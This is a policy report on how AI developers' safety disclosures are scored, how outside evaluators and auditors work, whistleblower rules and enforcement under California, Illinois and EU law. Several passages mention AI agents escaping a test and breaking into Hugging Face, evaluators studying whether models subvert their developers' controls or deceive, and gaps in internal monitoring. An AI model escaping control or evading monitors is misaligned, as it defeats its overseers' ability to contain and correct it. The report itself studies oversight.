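*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies that had signed. A company got a point only if the researchers found supporting evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13%.

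All 16 companies described what their models could do. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The companies had promised to protect the weights but not to publish how they did it, so a low score doesn't show that their security was poor. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting.

Some points were also too easy to earn. Several companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments were so vague that the two scorers, working separately, disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 decisions.

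Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked for more specific information in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third and latest edition of an index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. They assessed the main models of 13 companies as of May 2025 against 100 yes-or-no criteria, on topics ranging from training data to rules on misuse. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

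The last column of this table counts only the ten criteria on a model's risks and safeguards, which are the most relevant to misuse:

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Risk and safeguard criteria met in 2025, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 7 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1 |
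| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 1 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 0 |

OpenAI's total is less than half that of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, but OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safeguards. The totals are misleading here because every criterion counts equally. A company can earn three points by publishing the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of training, but only one by assessing risks before release and publishing the results at launch.

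IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But the model whose costs it disclosed has 8 billion parameters and cost about $10 million. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model that size would need more than 200 trillion tokens of training text to reach the EU's threshold. IBM's example is therefore weak evidence of what a company would disclose if its model might help someone build a weapon.

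Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the test is harder. Of the 100 criteria, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports dropped from 74% to 30%. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that did not submit one, and these scored on average about half as much as those companies wrote themselves. Mistral was one of the six, and its main model had also changed from open to closed, so its fall from 55 to 18 has several causes.

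Some of the decline is real, however. OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and did not disclose which behaviours the model was meant to avoid, although it had done so for Llama 2.

Companies also disclose more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI assessed risks before release and published the results with the model. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

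A company may also lose a point because the scorers overlooked a page containing the information. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for six companies. On average, it found extra information for 13 criteria per company and, for eight, overlooked information that people had found. Rishi Bommasani, a lead researcher on the index who also worked on the White House study, helped write the EU Code of Practice and California's policy report. All four may therefore overlook the same kinds of information worth disclosing.

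### What experts make of the documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert grades to try to distinguish careful safety frameworks from empty ones, which a yes-or-no criterion can't do. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas each expert knew.

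Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the previous edition, from December 2025, OpenAI had a C+ and xAI a D.

The three leading companies did best in information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and the other two a B-. But several of the ten indicators in this area give credit for signing the EU Code or the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's own survey, or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can do all of this without disclosing what its tests found. This may help explain how Google DeepMind earned a B- in this area although Google had met only three of the ten risk and safeguard criteria a year earlier.

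The advantage of expert judgement is clearest for xAI. A checklist would have given the company a point for having a published framework. But the experts gave it a D for safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute noted that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment.

The grades are harder to check than the points. The seven experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. One of the experts founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. That is a reason to want to see how the grades were reached, though it doesn't make them wrong.

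### The Hiroshima reports

Companies can also describe their practices in a standard questionnaire. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, as part of their Hiroshima process, and asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor its use. The resulting questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, opened in February 2025. It covers how organisations identify and manage risks, govern themselves, label AI-generated content and support safety research, among other subjects. The OECD publishes the answers.

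The first round produced 25 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations whose answers the OECD analysed, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The OECD concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate them. These conclusions may be right, but they are based on the organisations' own accounts.

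Comparing the answers was also difficult. A commentary from UDLAP, a Mexican university, recommends tighter guidance for open-ended questions and more structure to make reports easier to compare. It also recommends clearer reporting on audits that separates what a company has done from what it intends to do. A statement such as "we conduct red-teaming before deployment" could describe a company that tests every model for a month or one that has just adopted the policy.

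Participation did not grow for some time. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from a digital policy group, still listed 25 organisations with published reports in May 2026. Later that month the OECD launched a simpler second version, with different questions for companies that build models and those that only use them. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that have pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not listed, although they could still submit reports. Wider participation may spread good habits, but reports from organisations like the school add nothing to public knowledge of the riskiest models.

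### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 several leading developers released important models without the usual safety document. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March but didn't publish a model card until mid-April. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card the following month.

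A delay of a few weeks matters because outsiders know least about a new model just after its release, when many people are trying it for the first time. Google's explanation also shows that a developer can postpone its duty to disclose by calling a release an experiment, even though the public can already use the model and misuse would be just as harmful.

Under California's law, in force since January 2026, a company could not avoid publishing a report on a new frontier model just by calling the release experimental. It would also have to defend the claim that the public trial was mainly a way to evaluate the model.

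Whether OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 would hold today depends on how much computation was used to train the model. Only IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues how much computation their final training run used, so outsiders often can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law.

### Whether the documents are true

None of these measures can confirm that a developer reported its tests honestly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It also uses journalism and outside tests of public models, so it may catch a company whose model behaves worse than its model card describes. The White House study used only what companies had published about themselves.

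| Measure | Does a document exist? | Is it informative? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House study | Yes, if the scorers can find it | Only against a low minimum | No |
| Transparency Index | Yes, if the scorers can find it | Yes, point by point, but not whether a test was a good one | No, but it records whether outsiders could repeat a test |
| AI Safety Index | Yes | Yes, as a matter of expert opinion | Only where outside evidence contradicts the company |
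| Hiroshima reports | Yes | Partly, because answers are hard to compare | No |

The Transparency Index comes closest to testing whether companies' disclosures are true by checking whether they have published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their risk tests. Only IBM had. Other companies could publish these materials for ordinary tests of bias or accuracy with little downside. For tests on biological weapons, the prompts may be dangerous, so outsiders would need confidential access to repeat the tests.

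A company can also mislead by leaving things out, and scorers can't detect the omissions if they don't know what happened. Someone scoring OpenAI's publications, for example, would have found the 27 incidents it disclosed but not the others that California alleges.

### What has changed since the laws took effect

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index provides the best evidence so far that binding rules affect publication. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks or updates as American and European deadlines approached. The timing is consistent with the laws being the cause but doesn't prove it. Twelve companies had already published or updated frameworks in 2025, before California's duties began, and models had become much more capable in the meantime, which was another reason to revise the frameworks.

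There is clearer evidence that companies write with the rules in mind. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU Code was published, and Wan and colleagues point out that the Code names it as a systemic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for their legal duties. In these cases, the law seems to have influenced which subjects the companies cover and in which documents they make their commitments.

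More detailed documents have not always contained firmer promises. The Future of Life Institute found that some of the new frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous level. Competition is probably the main reason, though the legal risk of making a firm promise may also contribute.

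Mistral's result shows why public scores may miss the effect of European rules. The institute ranked Mistral last and remarked on the contrast with the EU's lead in regulation. But Mistral has signed the EU Code, so it could be telling the AI Office a great deal in confidence, which outsiders can't verify, while failing on public disclosure.

The Transparency Index can't yet show what the laws have changed, because its latest scores date from December 2025, a month before California's duties began. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's rule on training-data summaries to raise scores from 2026, and they aligned some of their criteria with the Commission's template. If they keep those criteria the same, the next edition should show whether companies that disclosed almost nothing about their training data in 2025 have started to. If they have, that would be good evidence that a law can make companies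 publish a document, but it would provide little evidence about misuse.

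## Outside evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

Suppose someone doubts Halden's claim that its safeguards stop nine in ten attempts to get help with a toxin. An outside evaluator can repeat the test on the model. An auditor can check Halden's records to see whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework. An employee may know that a manager left the worst results out of the records.

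| | Evaluator | Auditor | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can discover | What the model can do, and whether its safeguards hold | Whether the company followed its framework and the law | What managers hid or ignored |
| Access they need | The model, ideally without safeguards, and earlier results | Documents, logs and interviews with staff | None beyond their job |
| Who pays | The developer or donors | The developer | Nobody, and the employee may lose a career |
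| Who can publish | The evaluator, on terms agreed with the developer | In Illinois the developer, which may redact | The employee, but often without legal protection |

### The EU's duty to use outside evaluators

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, test a model for systemic risks. California requires a large developer only to disclose how far outsiders took part, so a developer could comply by reporting that none did.

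Evaluators count as independent under the Code if they don't depend on the developer for money, operations or management and can reach their own conclusions. They also need secure systems and expertise in the risk they are testing for. The developer must give them adequate computing power and access, including, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't store or analyse the evaluators' prompts without permission, which makes it harder to tune a model to pass those particular tests.

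The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. For a launch on 2 March 2027, Halden's evaluators would have to start by 2 February. The outside laboratory in the earlier example had only two weeks, so Halden would need a good explanation for the shorter period.

A signatory can skip outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe" to an earlier reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could easily qualify, but a new flagship normally scores too high.

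The exception works less well when benchmarks become too easy, because the old and new models can both score 99% even if the new model is much more capable. The Code partly addresses this by requiring up-to-date benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error. The reference model may also never have had an outside evaluation. This is because a model already on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

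The other exception applies when a company searches early and still can't appoint qualified evaluators. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible in a field with few evaluators, but a company might also fail to find any because it offers unattractive terms.

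The Code's rules on outside evaluation don't give evaluators a right to publish. The AI Office should receive any available reports from evaluators with the Model Report, but the public may never learn that an evaluator disagreed with the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every model in use. Testing the final version of OpenAI's models could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development. Apollo has an interest in this position because its business is evaluating models, but OpenAI's admission that its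 monitoring had gaps supports the argument.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

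OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

The assignments are fairly narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Both projects mainly concern models that misbehave on their own, so they won't show how much a model helps someone make a weapon. They could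 still uncover weak monitoring, which also matters for misuse.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies a White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but not Altman's promise. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers could wrongly assume from a finding of no problems that the evaluators had been able to look everywhere.

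### Whether an invited evaluator will criticise its host

METR's earlier work on Anthropic is the best evidence on this question. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published that criticism and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

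METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

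The wording matters because Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research partly by a doubling of the normal pace. Nobody could have discovered the difference between the two versions by reading only the public one. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence, so readers had to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

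Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

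METR has published criticisms, which suggests that friendship doesn't keep it silent. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. Even an honest evaluator may soften a report to keep its access.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit of this kind mainly checks the company's conduct, so the auditor may never need to test the model. Morrison Foerster and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the procedure, which would work like this for Halden:

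1. **Start.** Halden must retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as large after that date, or shortly before it, has 90 days.
2. **Choosing the auditor.** Halden picks a third party with demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and Halden can't make payment depend on the result.
3. **Examination.** The auditor checks whether Halden has complied with the law, including the promises in its framework, and assesses the internal controls meant to keep it compliant.
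4. **Report.** The auditor states whether Halden has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The report also sets out the methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.
5. **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, Halden publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and keeps the original for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

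The auditor can discover from invoices and test logs that Halden bought fewer hours of outside testing than its framework promised. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has little to measure. A clean audit therefore shows that a company roughly kept its promises, but not that its model is safe.

The copy the state routinely receives is also redacted. Officials can learn from it that Halden broke a promise, but they may need the original to judge how serious the breach was.

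### The comparison with financial auditing

Financial auditors also take their fees from the companies they examine, sometimes with terrible results. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Andersen would have risked losing both fees if it had reported the debts.

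In 2002 Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling those companies many other services. It required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor and the lead audit partner to rotate after five years, and it created a board to set standards and inspect audit firms.

Illinois has adopted part of this model. Its ban on financial interests and result-based fees removes the most direct incentives for bias, but an auditor may still want Halden's business next year. The two law firms do not mention a rotation rule or a board that inspects the auditors.

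The lack of standards for AI audits is a larger gap. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Levi and colleagues put it. Accountants developed such standards for financial statements, and they can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules that the company didn't write. An AI auditor compares Halden's conduct mainly with Halden's own framework. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same filter test was adequate, with no accepted rule to settle it.

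### California's AB 1

AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would have the state rather than the developer choose who evaluates large frontier developers. According to the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026), the bill would place the evaluators inside these companies and require the companies to assess catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release.

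The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue. It would therefore cover well-funded laboratories with no sales, which SB 53 exempts from its main duties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the EU's figure.

AB 1 would extend incident reporting to the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

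Having the state assign evaluators would address the most obvious conflict of interest, but the state would need people who could tell good evaluators from bad ones. Giving more outsiders access to unreleased models would also give thieves more accounts to target. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects that its technical problems will need fixing. Some OpenAI employees have praised it.

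California's attorney general backs AB 1, but the bill is still only a proposal. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. A separate bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would have independent evaluators verify developers' monthly reports on their models and use of computing power.

### Whistleblowers

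An evaluator might not know which test to ask about, and an auditor might receive records that look complete but are missing something. An employee can know about both the test and the missing records without special access. But the employer controls the employee's salary, reputation and often valuable shares. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares.

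Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or punish them for doing so. Illinois defines the protected employees and reports in almost the same way. The EU's rules come from its general whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Many kinds of worker, including contractors, trainees and former staff |
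| What they can report | A catastrophic risk that puts the public in specific and substantial danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
| Where they can report it | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | The company or an authority, and the public in limited cases |

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers in California and Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company updates the person who made the report every month and tells its officers and directors about reports every quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report.

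*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards. Earlier drafts had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) had already reported that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

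The job requirement excludes people who may be well placed to notice trouble. If a Halden product engineer learns that the company deleted a bad test result, the engineer may fall outside SB 53's protection because assessing risk is someone else's job. "Illusion" is still too strong a word, because an older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected breaches of the law to the authorities. The engineer therefore probably has some protection if the deletion was illegal, but would lose SB 53's main addition, which is protection for reporting dangers when nobody has broken a law.

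The high threshold for danger could also discourage whistleblowers. Suppose an OpenAI employee had told the attorney general that agents had escaped from a test and entered another company's systems. California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report that event, so not reporting it apparently did not break the reporting rule. To be protected, the employee would therefore have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape revealed a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Someone worried about being fired might not want to argue that in court.

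SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist. There is a good reason for this, since a leak could expose a dangerous method or an unrepaired weakness, but the public then depends on officials to act on what employees report.

The EU protects more people, but mainly those who work in Europe, and many of the relevant employees work in San Francisco. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also thought the existing law was inadequate and asked the AI Office for a dedicated channel that would allow anonymous communication. The office opened a channel in November 2025. AB 1 would strengthen California's protections, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

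### Too few examiners, often chosen by the examined

The EU Code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator reflects a shortage of qualified people. Suppose 200 models a year each needed a team of five for 20 working days. That is 20,000 days of work, or a year's full-time work for about 90 people. If each of the Code's four named risks needed its own team, the work would take more than 360 people. They would need rare skills, and the companies they examine can offer them much higher salaries.

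More access doesn't solve this. Irene Solaiman, who devised the scale of release levels and is now Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. One of their co-writers works at Transluce, which would benefit from such a policy, but that doesn't disprove the shortage.

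Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid when there are few evaluators. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for evaluations and relied on donations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Accenture has had a partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one partner, but it still has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

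Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California Governor Newsom signed two laws in September, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month supporting standards for independent evaluation. Common standards would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient evaluator, and a registry would help people find good ones.

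Neither measure changes who hires the examiner. AB 1 would, by having the state assign examiners. A state could also charge developers a fee and pay the examiners itself, so that developers don't pay them directly. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, but still lets them hire their own auditors.

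## How the rules are enforced

To punish a developer, a regulator has to learn of a breach and prove that the developer broke a clear duty. The penalty also has to be large enough to matter. California has been able to seek fines against large frontier developers since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to impose them since August. By early December neither had announced a fine under these powers.

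### What California and New York can fine

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can face a fine if it does any of four things:

1. It fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or the document does not comply with the law.
2. It makes a statement that SB 53 forbids, such as a misleading claim about catastrophic risk.
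3. It fails to report a critical safety incident.
4. It fails to follow its own safety framework.

The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. (Some summaries wrongly give the limit as $10 million.) Only the attorney general can sue for it. Watchdog groups and companies whose systems a model has attacked can't sue under this section, though a watchdog group with good evidence can complain to the attorney general.

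The section has no rule for counting violations. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company from earlier in this report, promised in its framework to monitor every model it uses internally, then left one unmonitored for 90 days. The maximum fine would be $1 million if a court counted one violation, or $90 million if it counted one for each day. The section also doesn't require intent for a fine, so a company that misread its own framework could still be liable, though an honest mistake might count as less severe.

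New York's governor announced in December 2025 that the RAISE Act would carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators passed that June had set the limits at $10 million and $30 million. In Illinois, annual audits should make some breaches easier to discover.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the fourth kind of violation came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for a new coding model, the first it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model passed the company's thresholds on all three cyber tests. In simulated network attacks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

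The dispute was over how OpenAI had promised to handle such a model inside the company. OpenAI's rules are in a table that lists capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards they require in separate columns. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column calls for protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition.

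According to the risk column, a model that could get around OpenAI's technical controls and also had long-range autonomy might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California's law because GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold for cyber capability without the required misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company was confident it had complied. OpenAI had already said in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex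 lacked the autonomy.

The table's layout supports the Midas Project's reading, because the duty is in one column and the supposed condition is in another. People had also read it that way before anyone had a stake in the answer. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, and did not mention autonomy as a condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

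OpenAI's reading is still defensible. The risk column gives the purpose of the safeguards, and a court might decide that a duty goes no further than its purpose. A second table in the framework, on capabilities that OpenAI was still researching, doesn't settle the question. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category, which could mean any such model or only one that also has long-range autonomy.

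Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether the model had that autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for it, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. But when Irregular, an outside security company, tested whether the model could plan and carry out attacks in several stages, it solved none of the challenges.

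OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also couldn't measure the model's autonomy properly, but in that case it assumed that the model had too little to matter. The second assumption spared the company a duty it was not ready to meet. By its own account, its monitoring of internal use checked activity only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

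The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, it had announced no action over the model. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in a later version of the framework. In August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By then, agents running on later models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. This is close to the kind of event the disputed safeguards were meant to prevent, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

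### Whether a company can be held to its own words

The best argument for California's approach is that the Midas Project found the possible breach within days, because OpenAI had published both its promise and an account of what it had done.

Proving a breach would be harder. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and on that principle any ambiguity should count against OpenAI. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and courts are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. If they applied that second principle here, a company could reduce its exposure to fines by writing an unclear framework. The state might also have to show that the promise was legally binding, since OpenAI keeps a separate governance framework for its legal duties.

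On the same day it published the system card, OpenAI explained what it had meant in the framework. Changing the framework instead would have required OpenAI to publish and justify the change under SB 53. By calling its explanation a clarification, a company can get much the same result without admitting a change. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, provided it follows the current version and is honest about it.

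California can probably enforce a duty that a developer wrote for itself if the duty contains a number, a date or a named step, such as 200 hours of outside testing. It will struggle to enforce one that depends on a capability only the developer has measured, with tests the developer considers inadequate. Requiring companies to settle disputed wording in writing before a release would help.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also needs staff who can judge the technical evidence. He said in February that he was building an AI oversight and accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). At the time, his office was investigating sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, a more visible harm than a missing internal safeguard.

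### The EU's powers

The EU's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that become more intrusive step by step. The Commission could use them on Halden as follows:

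- **Article 91.** It requires Halden to hand over documents, such as its Model Report or a summary of its training data.
- **Article 92.** If the documents aren't enough, or a panel of scientists has warned of a systemic risk, it tests the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or to the source code.
- **Article 93.** If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can tell Halden to comply, add safeguards, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. Halden can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.
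- **Article 101.** It can fine Halden up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information or access. Officials who suspect that a safeguard test was weak can ask for the records or repeat the test, which is a major advantage over a system that relies on published documents. The Commission also imposes fines itself, while California's attorney general has to win them in court. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, so a company can't escape it by writing a vague framework, though the company and the Commission may still disagree about what the duty requires.

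The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and plans to use its formal powers where these talks are not sufficient. Talks can get a poor test fixed in weeks, while a contested investigation might take years. But outsiders rarely learn what officials asked for in the talks, or what they let a company avoid.

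Limited staff may be another reason to prefer talks. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU expand its supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030. He compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforced the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger, and its members had years of experience in competition cases. Within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms in 2023, the Commission had opened proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, Meta and others followed. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the rules more seriously.

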